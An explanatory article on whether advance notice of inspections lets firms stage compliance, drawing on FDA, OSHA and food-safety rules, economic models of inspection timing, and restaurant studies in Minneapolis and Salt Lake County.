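# Announced and Unannounced Inspections: Evidence on Whether Advance Notice Lets Firms Stage Compliance

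## Kinds of notice and what firms can do with it

In an inspection, an outsider visits a firm, hospital or factory to check whether it follows a set of rules. The inspector may work for a government agency, a private body that accredits hospitals, or an auditing company brought in at a customer's request. In an announced inspection, the firm learns the date in advance, usually by weeks or months. In an unannounced one, it learns of the visit when the inspector arrives. The concern about announced inspections is that a firm that knows the date can look better on that day than on other days.

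An inspection produces a written record of the violations the inspector saw, and usually a grade that determines what happens next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, sorts its drug-plant inspections into three classes. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the mildest class means few or no deficiencies, the middle one leaves corrections to the plant, and the most serious warrants regulatory action. A hospital's funding may depend on the result, because hospitals can use accreditation to qualify for Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) renews the government's recognition of one accreditor, Joint Commission, until July 2030.

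The date matters because inspectors see only a few of the days on which a plant makes drugs for patients. By GAO's count, FDA made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 and had 4,743 plants to cover in January 2024, or roughly one visit per plant every four and a half years.

### From months of warning to none

Some firms get months of notice. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, report that hospital accreditors around the world usually set the date of a survey (the health-care word for an inspection visit) six to twelve months ahead. Denigan-Macauley (2020), in *Drug Safety*, testimony to the US Senate on GAO's behalf, said that foreign drug plants generally got 12 weeks' notice from FDA investigators based in the United States, but zero to five days from those working in the agency's China and India offices.

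Short notice runs from a few hours to a few days. In its 2026 operations manual, FDA tells investigators to telephone a domestic maker of medical devices at least five calendar days before a routine inspection. The investigator also tells the firm the type of inspection, its likely length, the size of the team and, where possible, some of the records the team may want to see, so the firm knows which files to put in order. The firm needs a valid reason to ask for another date, and the new date should fall within five days of the original. The Joint Commission gives some outpatient providers, such as sleep centres and office-based surgery practices, seven days' notice, according to *The Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet*.

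Some firms know roughly when an inspection will come but not the exact day. *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires every standard survey of a nursing home to be unannounced and to take place within 15 months of the last. It also requires a statewide average interval of 12 months or less. A home that has gone 14 months without a survey can therefore expect one within the next month. As a hypothetical example, if a state spread its surveys evenly between month 9 and month 15, a home at nine months would face a one-in-six chance of a visit in the coming month. That chance would rise to one in three at twelve months and to certainty at fourteen.

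Hospitals have a similar calendar. Yale New Haven Hospital told staff in a notice, *The window is now open*, that the period for its three-yearly Joint Commission survey had begun on September 1. Morrissey (2025) reports in *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* that Joint Commission has dropped "blackout dates", days on which an organisation could ask surveyors to stay away.

In an unannounced inspection, the firm hears nothing before the inspector arrives. It may still guess when the visit will come, so some unannounced inspections are more of a surprise than others. The rule for agencies that provide care in patients' homes, in eCFR's *Unannounced surveys*, addresses this by requiring surveys to be both unannounced and "as unpredictable in their timing as possible".

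Agencies disagree about how much notice they can give and still call a visit unannounced. In its own inspection records, FDA uses the word only for visits with no notification before arrival. But according to GAO, FDA's pilot programme comparing the two kinds of visit, which began in India and China in 2022, counts visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced and those with eight weeks or more as preannounced. If a plant learns on Monday of a visit on Wednesday, the inspection is announced under the first definition but unannounced under the second. Ehlers and colleagues also group short notice with no notice when they describe the alternative to announced surveys. Joint Commission keeps its seven-day category separate, though its *Changes Announced for the Survey/Review Notification Policy* describes an older practice of emailing organisations by 7:30 on the morning of a visit. Morrissey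 describes the current practice as stricter.

Three days' notice gives a firm plenty of time to clean a building or tidy a file, so a study that finds little difference between "announced" and "unannounced" visits may have compared two kinds of announced visit.

### Who gives notice now

US workplaces have the plainest rule. Under OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, a regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, inspectors may not give advance notice except in four situations:

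- there is an apparent imminent danger, and the employer should remove it as quickly as possible;
- the inspection works best after business hours or needs special preparation;
- representatives of the employer and the workers, or other necessary staff, would otherwise be absent;
- the agency's area director decides that notice would make an effective and thorough inspection more likely.

The area director has broad discretion, so much of the protection comes from a separate rule that limits the warning to 24 hours, except in cases of imminent danger or other unusual circumstances. Anyone who gives notice without authority risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

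FDA's policy on notice varies by product and location. Its manual requires notice for routine inspections of medical-device makers but advises that notice may be inappropriate for food establishments and blood banks. The stated purpose of notice is to have the right people and records on hand. For foreign inspections, the manual describes notice as the usual practice and adds visas, travel, access and cost as reasons for it. In May 2025, however, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, reports that 87% of visits by FDA's India office and 61% of those by its China office have been unannounced so far in fiscal year 2026, but it does not define "unannounced".

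State and local health departments are the main regulators of restaurants in the United States, and they generally make routine visits without notice. Contracts govern private audits more than statutes do. In food-safety certification, a food manufacturer hires an auditing company to assess it against a standard that retailers ask for. In a social audit, an auditor checks working conditions at a supplier's factory, usually for the brands that buy from it. Notice for both kinds of audit varies considerably by scheme or buyer.

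| Inspection | Usual notice | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drug plants in the US | None | FDA gives notice only in specific programmes and cases |
| Foreign drug plants | Announced, often weeks ahead | FDA's India and China offices now make most visits unannounced |
| US workplaces | None; OSHA bans it | Four exceptions, normally with 24 hours' warning at most |
| US restaurants | Generally none for routine visits | State and local rules differ |
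| US hospital accreditation | None on the day, but a known window | Joint Commission gives notice only to some organisations outside the Medicare route |
| US nursing homes | None on the day, but a 15-month limit | Penalty of up to $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for tipping off a home |
| Private food-safety certification | Often a date agreed with the site | Some schemes include unannounced audits |
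| Social audits | A fixed date, a window or none | The buyer or audit programme chooses |

### Hiding, behaving and repairing

Suppose a restaurant owner with out-of-date chicken in the kitchen learns on Monday that an inspector will come on Friday. The owner could load the chicken into a van and park round the corner until the inspector has gone. This is concealment, because the business hides the chicken from the inspector but still has it and still means to serve it.

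The owner could also put soap at every sink and bring in an extra cook, so that nobody is too rushed to wash their hands, and then stop doing both on Saturday. This temporary compliance differs from concealment because the kitchen does meet the rule while the inspector is there, so even an inspector who looked harder would find nothing wrong.

Or the owner could replace a refrigerator that has been running too warm. This is a lasting repair because the new one keeps food cold on Friday and afterwards.

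Staging means changing what the inspector sees only for the duration of the visit, and it takes two forms, concealment and temporary compliance. It makes an inspection misleading because people use the result to judge other days. A diner who reads a good grade in the window wants to know about tonight's dinner, and the grade doesn't help if the restaurant earned it by hiding things in a van during the visit. If the restaurant earned it by installing a new refrigerator, the grade is still accurate tonight. The inspector may never learn that the old refrigerator ran warm for a year, and an owner who repairs things only when a visit is coming will leave them broken in between. That is a drawback of giving notice, but it concerns how firms behave between visits, not whether the inspector's account of the repaired kitchen is accurate.

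People who discuss notice often don't distinguish between these responses. Denigan-Macauley warned that long notice may have let foreign drug manufacturers fix problems before the inspection, but "fix" could mean installing a new air filter or keeping the plant unusually tidy for a week. Critics cited by Ehlers and colleagues complain more specifically that announced surveys lead hospitals to "put on a show". J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a commercial compliance service, says OSHA bans advance notice to prevent "speedy alteration or disguise", which comes close to naming temporary compliance and concealment separately. OSHA makes an exception for imminent danger so that employers will fix the hazard. When a trench is about to collapse, getting the employer to shore it up today matters much more than having an inspector see it in its usual state.

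The length of notice probably affects whether a firm fixes problems or stages compliance. Moving a box of chicken takes minutes and briefing the staff takes an afternoon, but ordering and fitting a commercial refrigerator may take weeks. If so, cutting notice from three months to three days would leave too little time for many repairs but enough for most staging. Short notice could then be a poor compromise, though it would still prevent slower staging, such as rewriting a year of records.

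### What an inspector records and what happens on an ordinary day

Detected compliance is what the inspector records. Ordinary-day compliance is how the firm behaves when nobody is checking, which is what the rules are meant to improve. Researchers want to know about ordinary-day compliance, but their data nearly always measure detected compliance.

An announced inspection can produce the same report whether a firm fixes violations temporarily or permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kitchen has 20 violations on an ordinary day and an inspector notices half of the violations present. An unannounced visit records 10. If the owner gets notice and temporarily fixes 8, 12 remain and the inspector records 6. The inspector also records 6 if the owner fixes those 8 permanently, but that kitchen stays at 12 violations, while the first returns to 20 the next morning.

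Advance notice can also help the inspector. If the manager is present and the temperature logs are ready, the inspector might find 10 of the 12 remaining violations instead of 6. The announced visit then records as many violations as the unannounced one, even though the owner hid 8. Equal counts therefore do not prove that no staging occurred.

A rise in recorded violations is just as hard to interpret. Conduct may have worsened, or inspectors may have become better at finding existing violations, perhaps because they stopped giving warning. They may also have visited different firms, which can matter a lot. The share of FDA drug inspections that ended in the most serious class rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in fiscal year 2021, but conditions at drug plants had not necessarily worsened that much. During the pandemic, FDA postponed most routine inspections, which are periodic checks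 not prompted by a particular problem, and prioritized some for-cause inspections, which follow a complaint, an incident or an earlier bad result. FDA officials told GAO that inspectors are more likely to find deficiencies on for-cause visits. Total inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so the number of serious results fell from roughly 217 to roughly 110 even though their share rose. The share returned to about its earlier level once routine inspections picked up again.

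Firms may also change their behavior when inspectors switch to unannounced visits, which makes violation counts harder to interpret. Inspectors might record more violations in the first year, when they catch kitchens unprepared, and fewer later if owners decide to stay ready all the time. Someone who looked only at the later years could conclude from the low counts that surprise visits find nothing, when the visits had actually changed how the kitchens were run. Because violation counts alone cannot separate these explanations, it helps to assign notice at random among similar firms, so that the groups differ only in the warning they get, or to use a measure that owners could not prepare for, such as a second visit the following week.

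## The case for surprise inspections

An inspector who arrives without warning may find the manager away and the records locked in a cabinet. People who favour surprise accept this because they think a firm with notice will stage compliance. US government auditors have criticised announced inspections of foreign drug plants on these grounds, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about AI developers, which could use a predictable schedule to curate documents or influence staff. The argument has five premises:

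1. The firm knows when the inspector is coming.
2. In the time it has, the firm can change what the inspector will see.
3. The change does not last.
4. The inspector cannot see through it.
5. Surprise removes the problem at a bearable cost.

The argument depends on all five. For example, if a factory tidies up for an announced visit and then stays tidy, its inspector has little reason to make the visit a surprise.

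### What would refute each premise

An announcement normally tells a firm the inspection date, although a letter to head office may never reach the people who run the plant. It is harder to tell what firms know about unannounced visits, since some, such as nursing homes, can work out roughly when the next one is due. Researchers could check whether firms add staff, order cleaning or pay overtime as a visit approaches. If none of this changed before announced visits, firms would seem not to know the date or not to act on it. If it changed just as much before unannounced visits, firms would seem to expect those too, and ending notice would achieve little.

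Researchers can test whether firms stage compliance by sorting violations by how long they take to fix. If firms do stage it, advance notice should reduce the violations that are quick to fix and leave most of the slow ones. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) found roughly this pattern in Las Vegas restaurants. If inspectors found quick-to-fix violations just as often with notice as without, that would be evidence against staging, unless notice had also helped them search.

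An inspector could test whether corrections last by returning unannounced two weeks after an announced inspection and checking the same items. If the corrections were still in place, the firm would have used the notice to make real repairs, and the case for surprise would be much weaker. But *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection and then drop nearly all of those responses as soon as it ends.

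An inspector with good enough sources may not need surprise. Payroll files and automatic temperature records cover days when nobody expected a visit, and workers may describe those days in private. A researcher could compare inspectors' reports with a record that the firm had no chance to prepare. If inspectors who gave notice identified the worst firms and judged how bad they were as accurately as inspectors who gave none, the premise behind surprise inspections would be false.

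In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2004) argues that law enforcement depends as much on what violators do to escape detection as on what the government does to catch them, and that theorists have largely ignored the violators' side. An inspector's chance of noticing a violation therefore falls as the firm puts more effort into hiding it, and advance notice gives the firm more time to do so.

The case for surprise could fail if firms learned of visits anyway, through a tip-off or a guess, or if surprise cost too much. Makofske describes a trade-off in which making visits harder to anticipate promotes compliance but costs regulators more. If an agency could afford only half as many visits without notice, each surprise visit would have to be worth at least two announced ones. Evidence that it was worth less would defeat the argument even if firms always staged compliance.

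### Sampling ordinary days

One reason to inspect by surprise is that random visits can show how often firms break a rule. Suppose a kitchen breaks a hygiene rule on 100 of its 250 working days. An inspector who picks a day at random has a 40% chance of arriving on one of those 100 days. The inspector can learn little about that kitchen from a single visit, but an inspector who made one random visit to each of 1,000 kitchens like it would find about 400 breaking the rule, and could correctly conclude that such kitchens break it about 40% of the time.

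Now suppose all 1,000 kitchens know the date and follow the rule on that day. The inspector finds no violations, and would find none in 10,000 such kitchens either. More visits reduce the error from chance, but not the error from inspecting only on days the kitchens have prepared for.

Unannounced inspections don't necessarily happen at random times. Inspectors who always arrive on weekday mornings see only how a business runs at those times. If a restaurant is at its worst during the Saturday dinner rush, they will miss that, just as they would if they had given notice.

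Staging does less harm when people only want to compare firms. If notice improves every firm's result by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Something similar seems to happen in nursing homes. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that inspection ratings predict which homes are better than others, even though they are unlikely to reflect how good any home is in absolute terms. A family can use such ratings to choose between two homes, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many homes are unsafe. The ranking may also not hold in other settings, because the worst firms have the most to hide and may become the most skilled at staging.

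### Deterring violations on days without a visit

The other reason concerns the days on which no inspector comes. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic idea in an essay of 1968: people weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment and their chance of receiving it. The essay appears in a later collection as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. For inspections, Makofske gives the expected cost of a violation as the penalty multiplied by the chance that an inspector comes and detects it. A firm that cares only about money will therefore comply on a given day if

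**chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > saving from not complying that day.**

A hypothetical food factory saves $500 each day it skips a cleaning procedure. On any working day, there is a 1 in 250 chance that an inspector will come. The inspector always notices skipped cleaning.

With a penalty of $100,000, the factory expects to lose $400 by skipping the cleaning on a given day. Skipping saves $500, so the factory skips every day despite the risk of a surprise inspection. Over 250 days it saves $125,000 and expects to pay $100,000 in penalties. The surprise inspection deters skipping only if the penalty is more than $125,000. At $150,000, for example, the expected loss is $600 a day, so the factory cleans every day.

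If the factory knows the inspection date, it cleans on that day, skips the other 249 and saves $124,500 without paying a penalty. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because the factory's chance of paying it is already zero.

| Penalty | Expected loss per day of skipping, under surprise | Days cleaned out of 250, under surprise | Days cleaned out of 250, known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $400 | 0 | 1 |
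| $150,000 | $600 | 250 | 1 |
| $10 million | $40,000 | 250 | 1 |

Short notice can undo deterrence as completely as long notice. If an agency picks inspection dates at random but calls three days ahead, a factory can skip cleaning until the call comes. It then risks being caught only for violations that take more than three days to fix.

Detection matters as much as surprise. If inspectors notice skipped cleaning only half the time, the expected loss under the $150,000 penalty falls from $600 to $300 a day, and the factory goes back to skipping. To deter skipping, the agency would then need a penalty above $250,000, a daily chance of a visit above 1 in 150, or better inspectors.

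The example also depends on the factory never being sure that it won be inspected the next day. If the agency made exactly one visit in every 250-day year, on a random day, a factory facing the $150,000 penalty would clean until the inspector came and then stop until the new year. It would clean on about 125 days on average. To deter the factory all year, the agency has to be willing to return the day after a visit. But if the chance of a visit is 1 in 250 every day, regardless of earlier visits, more than a third of factories will go a whole year without one. Legislators may find that hard to defend after an accident, which could be one reason for rules like the 15-month limit for nursing homes.

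Food inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, offer some evidence on both sampling and deterrence. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting places such as hospital and nursing-home kitchens by video call, at times scheduled in advance. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, found that these inspections detected far fewer violations than earlier in-person visits. When inspectors next came in person, they recorded 28% more violations than the average before the video calls began. If the kitchens had only been hiding their usual violations from the camera, the count should have returned to its old level. The excess suggests that the kitchens had become laxer, as the deterrence argument predicts, although some of it could be violations that the video inspections missed and nobody corrected.

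### When a known date works better

Economists have built several models of when an inspector should keep the date secret. Their conclusions differ in places, mostly because they make different assumptions about what an inspection reveals and what the inspector wants.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, starts with police who can watch only part of a road and can punish only the speeding they see. Drivers speed wherever the benefit to them exceeds the expected fine. Suppose the road is 100 miles long, the fine is $100, and drivers gain $5 from speeding over any one mile. If the police hide ten cars, each covering one mile, a driver faces a 10% chance of a fine on every mile. The expected fine is $10 per mile, so nobody speeds. If the police have only two cars to hide, the expected fine falls to $2 and everybody speeds everywhere. The police then do better to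 announce where the cars are, because drivers will at least slow down on those two miles.

Lazear concludes that keeping police locations secret works when the threat of being caught, spread over the whole road, is still strong enough to change how drivers behave. When detection is too expensive for that, the police should concentrate enforcement in certain places and announce where. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. A vague syllabus can get able students to study everything, since any topic might come up and learning each one takes them little effort. Students who find learning hard may give up, and they learn more if the teacher announces exactly what the test will cover.

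The food factory with the $100,000 penalty is like the road with two police cars. Surprise inspections produce no clean days there, while an announced inspection produces one. Announcing the inspection works better, but one clean day a year does little for the people who eat the food.

An agency in this position would do better to concentrate its visits in an announced period, keeping the exact days secret, than to name a single day. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that police with limited resources can sometimes do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. The food agency could announce that all its visits will fall within a particular 125 days, raising the daily chance of a visit to 1 in 125 during that period. The factory's expected loss from skipping cleaning would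 rise from $400 to $800 a day, and it would clean on 125 days instead of none.

### Reputation and the value of information

Lazear's drivers can slow down in a second and leave no trace of their earlier speed, but a hospital or school cannot change its quality that quickly. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm whose quality is either high or low and tends to persist for a while. Effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The firm pays no fines. Its profits depend on its reputation, meaning the public's belief about its quality, and each inspection publicly reveals its actual quality. The regulator commits to a policy in advance and wants the firm to make a full effort at all times.

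If the regulator cares only about effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, however recent the last one. With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work hard just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to schedule inspections close enough together to motivate the firm even then. As the next date approaches, the firm has more reason to work than it needs, so some of the money spent on inspections is wasted. A constant chance of inspection avoids this waste because it gives the firm just enough reason to work at every moment.

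The mathematics shows how large the difference can be. Let *r* be the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, *λ* the rate at which its quality is liable to change, and *k* the cost of effort. If *T* is the time until the next inspection, the firm makes a full effort as long as the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) is at least

q = k(r + λ)/λ.

The exponential term shrinks as the inspection moves further away, because the firm cares less about distant profits and today's good quality may not last until the inspector comes. Fixed inspections satisfy the condition only if the gap between them is at most ln(1/q)/(r + λ). Random inspections satisfy it if they arrive at a rate of (r + λ)q/(1 − q).

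In one illustration, Varas and colleagues set *r* at 0.1, *λ* at 1 and *k* at 0.2, which makes *q* 0.22. If time is measured in years, fixed inspections then have to take place about every 1.4 years. Random ones need to take place only every 3.2 years on average, so the regulator can get the same effort from the firm with fewer than half as many visits.

A regulator may also want to know the firm's quality for its own sake, for instance to steer children towards better schools. This favours fixed dates, because random timing puts some visits too soon after the last one, when the regulator still knows how good the school is. That knowledge goes out of date quickly at first and more slowly later. If the firm's effort were no concern, the regulator should wait for a set period and then inspect.

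When both effort and information matter, the best policy can combine random inspections with fixed reviews. After an inspection, a firm is not visited again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest into a pool, from which it picks firms at random, regardless of how long they have been waiting. Varas and colleagues use restaurant hygiene as an example for random visits, because a restaurant could clean up just for an announced one. Their example for fixed reviews is aircraft safety, where finding a hazard in time matters most and some checks take place every 400 to 600 flight hours.

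Varas and colleagues find that expensive inspections favour random timing, while Lazear finds that expensive monitoring favours announcing. Their findings differ because they study different problems. Varas and colleagues require full effort and look for the cheapest way to get it, so they save money by making visits rarer and less predictable. Lazear allows for a budget too small to deter everyone and asks how to get the most compliance out of it. Which result applies to an agency therefore depends on whether it can afford to deter violations every day of the year.

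The result from Varas and colleagues may not carry over fully to ordinary regulation because their model leaves out fines and self-reporting. Many regulators can fine firms, and Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to push the best policy towards fixed dates, since fines provide some of the incentive to comply that random inspections would otherwise have to provide. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, include self-reporting and find that a regulator can get the most compliance from predictable inspection cycles, which it suspends while a firm admits to being out of compliance. This makes fixed dates more attractive where firms know about their own violations and have a reason to report them.

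### Preventing failures and producing breakthroughs

An inspector may also be able to discover what a firm did weeks ago. Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model this in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* A worker on a long project chooses at each moment whether to work or shirk. Working makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely, and either one ends the project. An employer pays for inspections and fires the worker if one uncovers past shirking. The employer wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working until the project ends.

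Researchers have found that random inspections are best when the job is mainly to prevent breakdowns, as with a guard at a nuclear plant. A guard who neglects the plant may well have an accident and lose the job long before a distant inspection date, so that inspection adds little reason to be careful. A possible inspection tomorrow adds much more, and random timing maintains that possibility every day.

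Predictable inspections are best when the job is mainly to produce a breakthrough, as in a start-up. An entrepreneur who does no work won't finish the project early, so he can expect to be inspected, and a known date strongly deters him from shirking. One who works may succeed before that date, and then the investor doesn't have to pay for the inspection.

Under Ball and Knoepfle's formulas, with the values they use to illustrate the two cases, random inspections cost about 24% less than fixed ones for preventing breakdowns and about 83% more for producing breakthroughs. The two schedules cost the same if work affects neither how soon the project succeeds nor how soon it fails, and inspections always reveal past shirking.

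In that last case, the worker gains nothing from knowing the date because he cannot erase what he has already done. Likewise, a factory with complete records that nobody can alter has no reason to comply only on the day of the visit. The case for known dates in this model therefore assumes that the firm cannot stage compliance.

Ball and Knoepfle also consider what happens when evidence of shirking can disappear once the worker starts working again. If it disappears quickly enough, the worker can do nothing for months and then work hard just before the inspection, so the best policy is to inspect at random. Varas and colleagues reach a similar result when changes in quality are very short-lived, so that good work in January has no effect on what an inspector sees in June. In both models, the case for surprise is therefore clearest for problems that firms can quickly fix and quickly let return.

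Whether the gain from unpredictability is worth the lost information depends on how strongly firms respond. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, estimated the gain and the loss for US nursing homes, which can already guess roughly when a visit is due. In their simulations, making the timing fully unpredictable produced as much extra effort as 10% more inspections would, and left regulators with 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week. A fixed schedule reduced the number of lives that inspections save by 12.9% and added less than 1% to what regulators knew. These figures suggest that surprise sacrifices little information for what it gains, but the fixed-schedule results are extrapolations, because the homes in the data knew only the approximate time of their next inspection.

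## The case for announcing inspections

The argument for surprise inspections is largely that an inspector who gives warning may not see the kitchen as it usually is. People who favour notice often aim instead to improve the kitchen. If a restaurant replaces a faulty refrigerator because a visit is coming, the health department has achieved that aim, and it matters much less that the inspector never saw the old one.

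### What notice can achieve

The people who work in a kitchen usually know more about its faults than an inspector who spends an hour or two there. In the earlier example of a kitchen with 20 violations, the owner learns of only 10 from a surprise visit. An owner with three weeks' notice can check the whole kitchen against the rules and fix violations the inspector would have missed.

Much of this work may be temporary, but the case for notice can still hold. Suppose the owner corrects 12 of the 20 violations before the visit, lets 8 return the next day and keeps 4 corrected for good. Counting each violation separately, the temporary corrections spare customers 8 days of violations, while the lasting ones spare them 1,460 days over the following year. A surprise visit would have prompted some of the same repairs, so only the rest count as a benefit of notice. Notice also lets the owner hide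 the 8 violations that return, which a surprise inspector might have caught and ended. Whether notice does more good than harm therefore depends on how many extra repairs it prompts and how long they last.

Notice also makes the right people and records available, which is FDA's stated reason for announcing inspections of medical-device makers. Kaskela, Sund and Lundén (2020), in *Efficacy of disclosed food safety inspections in restaurants*, favour unannounced inspections on the whole, but they accept that a responsible person can explain things the inspector would otherwise find unclear. A cook on the evening shift may not know where the training records are, and an inspector who can't find them may record a violation that the restaurant hasn't committed.

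Announcing an inspection can prevent a wasted trip. In Utah, Salt Lake Valley Health Department's *2012 Samuel J. Crumbine Award Application* (2012), an entry for a food-safety prize, describes follow-up visits as typically unannounced. The department makes an exception when a restaurant has to replace equipment and nobody knows when the replacement will arrive, since an inspector who came too early would find the old equipment still there. Wasted trips abroad cost far more because inspectors need flights and visas.

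Finally, an inspector can teach as well as police, and teaching is hard to do on a surprise visit. A manager in the middle of the lunch rush can't easily sit down to discuss how the kitchen cools its soup. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, inspectors normally arrive without warning, but after the state's food rules changed in October 2012, they scheduled the first routine visit so that key staff would be there to hear about the changes. *Restaurant inspections for Washtenaw County in April 2013* acknowledges that inspectors often observe fewer violations when they announce a visit, which may explain why results looked somewhat better than usual that winter.

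Hospital accreditors may set survey dates so far ahead for similar reasons, although the difficulty of gathering a hospital's senior staff could explain the practice just as well. The clearest attempts to test the improvement argument come from two American health departments, in Minneapolis and Salt Lake County.

### The Minneapolis programme

In June 2002, Minneapolis began giving restaurants two inspections a year, the first announced and the second unannounced. The city wanted to encourage "active managerial control", in which a restaurant's own managers find and deal with hazards in their kitchen before anyone falls ill.

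The announced visit began with an in-depth interview with the person in charge. The inspector asked how the kitchen handled food, assessed their understanding of foodborne illness, and discussed how to control the risks. The inspector then did a standard walk-through and gave the manager a report of the violations. Within a year, an inspector made an unannounced visit to check whether the restaurant had dealt with them.

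*Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) analysed 1,314 routine inspections from June 2001 to August 2003. Of these, 313 were announced. The restaurants that received them also had 343 unannounced inspections beforehand and 157 afterwards. The remaining 501 were unannounced inspections of restaurants that had no announced inspection during the study.

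The main comparison is between the 343 visits before the announced inspections and the 157 after them. This is a strength of the study because the restaurants had no warning of any of these visits. If they had merely tidied up for the announced inspections, the improvement should have disappeared by the time an inspector returned unannounced.

Two of the seven critical violations that the researchers analysed became significantly less common in restaurants that had announced visits. Inspectors cited managers for failing to show knowledge of disease prevention at 43% of visits before and 30% afterwards, a relative risk of 0.7. Citations for poor protection against cross-contamination, such as raw chicken touching salad, fell from 20% of visits to 9%, a relative risk of 0.4. Neither violation fell significantly over the same period in the restaurants without announced visits.

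The other violations show what probably happened around the announced visit itself:

| Violation | Unannounced visits before | Announced visits | Unannounced visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager lacks knowledge of disease prevention | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Poor protection against cross-contamination | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Cold food not held properly | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Food-contact surfaces not clean | 32% | 25% | 40% |
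| Equipment in poor repair | 36% | 14% | 17% |
| Food not protected in storage | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| Premises not clean | 51% | 12% | 40% |

Citations for dirty premises fell by three-quarters at the announced visit and then rose most of the way back, which is consistent with restaurants cleaning just for the visit. Citations for broken equipment fell and stayed low, which looks more like lasting repair. But Reske and colleagues think inspectors emphasized discussion and education over enforcement at announced visits, which may partly explain the low counts.

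Restaurants without announced visits also had fewer equipment, storage and cleanliness violations after the first year of the study, with relative risks of about 0.7 compared with that year. The fall in dirty premises after announced visits, a relative risk of 0.8, was no larger than this trend, so notice probably did not cause it. Equipment and storage violations fell further after announced visits, with relative risks of about 0.5. Cross-contamination violations had a relative risk of 0.8 in the other restaurants, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If that change was real, the announced visits cut these violations by about half rather than by 60%.

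### Notice or teaching?

Restaurants in the Minneapolis study received notice and an interview together. No group received only one of them, so the study can't show which helped. Of all the violations in the study, a manager's lack of knowledge about disease prevention is the one that a conversation on that subject should do most to correct. An inspector could in principle hold the same conversation after a surprise inspection or by appointment on another day.

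The results suggest that managers improved because inspectors taught them. Inspectors cited lack of knowledge slightly more often at announced visits than before them, so any studying managers did for the interview does not seem to have helped. Managers did better only afterwards. If preparation had caused the improvement, some of it should have been visible on the day of the visit.

Inspectors also had some freedom to choose which restaurants to visit first, based on food-safety needs. Before their announced visits, the restaurants in the programme did significantly worse than the others in four of the eleven categories analysed, including equipment and handwashing facilities. Restaurants that inspectors pick during a bad spell tend to improve whatever the inspectors do. This is less of a problem for the two main results, because the groups started fairly close together on both (43% against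 38% for managers' knowledge, and 20% against 16% for cross-contamination).

Inspectors presumably also knew which managers they had already interviewed. Whether a manager "demonstrates knowledge" is a matter of judgement, and an inspector who had spent an hour explaining cross-contamination to a manager might give that manager the benefit of the doubt.

The complaint records are harder to reconcile with the programme's success. Complaints of foodborne illness rose from 14.6 per 1,000 restaurant-months before the announced visit to 24.9 afterwards, whereas safer kitchens should have led to fewer complaints. In restaurants without an announced visit, the overall rate was 6.7 and hardly changed over the study.

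Reske and colleagues think restaurant size is the most likely explanation. Restaurants with illness complaints had a median of 150 seats, compared with 85 for those without. Larger restaurants were more likely to receive an announced inspection, and they also serve more people, so more people can complain about them.

Size explains well why the restaurants in the programme had more complaints than the others, but it explains the rise after the announced visit less well, because restaurants don't usually add seats at that point. Size could still explain the rise if inspectors visited the largest restaurants first, since those restaurants would then account for more of the months after a visit. The researchers also suggest that the interviews encouraged restaurants to report suspected illness, but they could not tell whether restaurant operators had prompted any of the complaints. There were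 too few confirmed outbreaks to settle the matter. The complaints are therefore weak evidence that announced visits did harm, but they also mean that the evidence for the programme's benefits comes entirely from inspectors' records.

### The Salt Lake County trial

Salt Lake County's health department avoided selection bias by choosing restaurants at random. In 2010 it assigned 63 to announced inspections and kept 59 on the usual unannounced ones. *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011), a National Environmental Health Association conference abstract, describes four inspections of each restaurant. The outcomes were the county's five most common critical violations: poor hygiene practices, wrong holding temperatures, unclean food equipment, cross-contamination and the wrong concentration of sanitiser.

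In the announced group, two of the five fell significantly. After adjustment for differences such as the type of food and whether customers could see into the kitchen, the odds ratio was 0.11 for personal hygiene and 0.19 for equipment cleanliness. If inspectors had found each of these violations at half of visits beforehand, those ratios would mean finding them at about 10% and 16% of visits afterwards. The control group showed no significant change in any of the five.

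Randomisation makes it unlikely that the department had picked restaurants that were about to improve. But the result supports the improvement argument only if the later inspections were unannounced. If inspectors recorded the lower counts on announced visits, the trial shows that restaurants look cleaner when they know someone is coming, as defenders of unannounced inspections argue.

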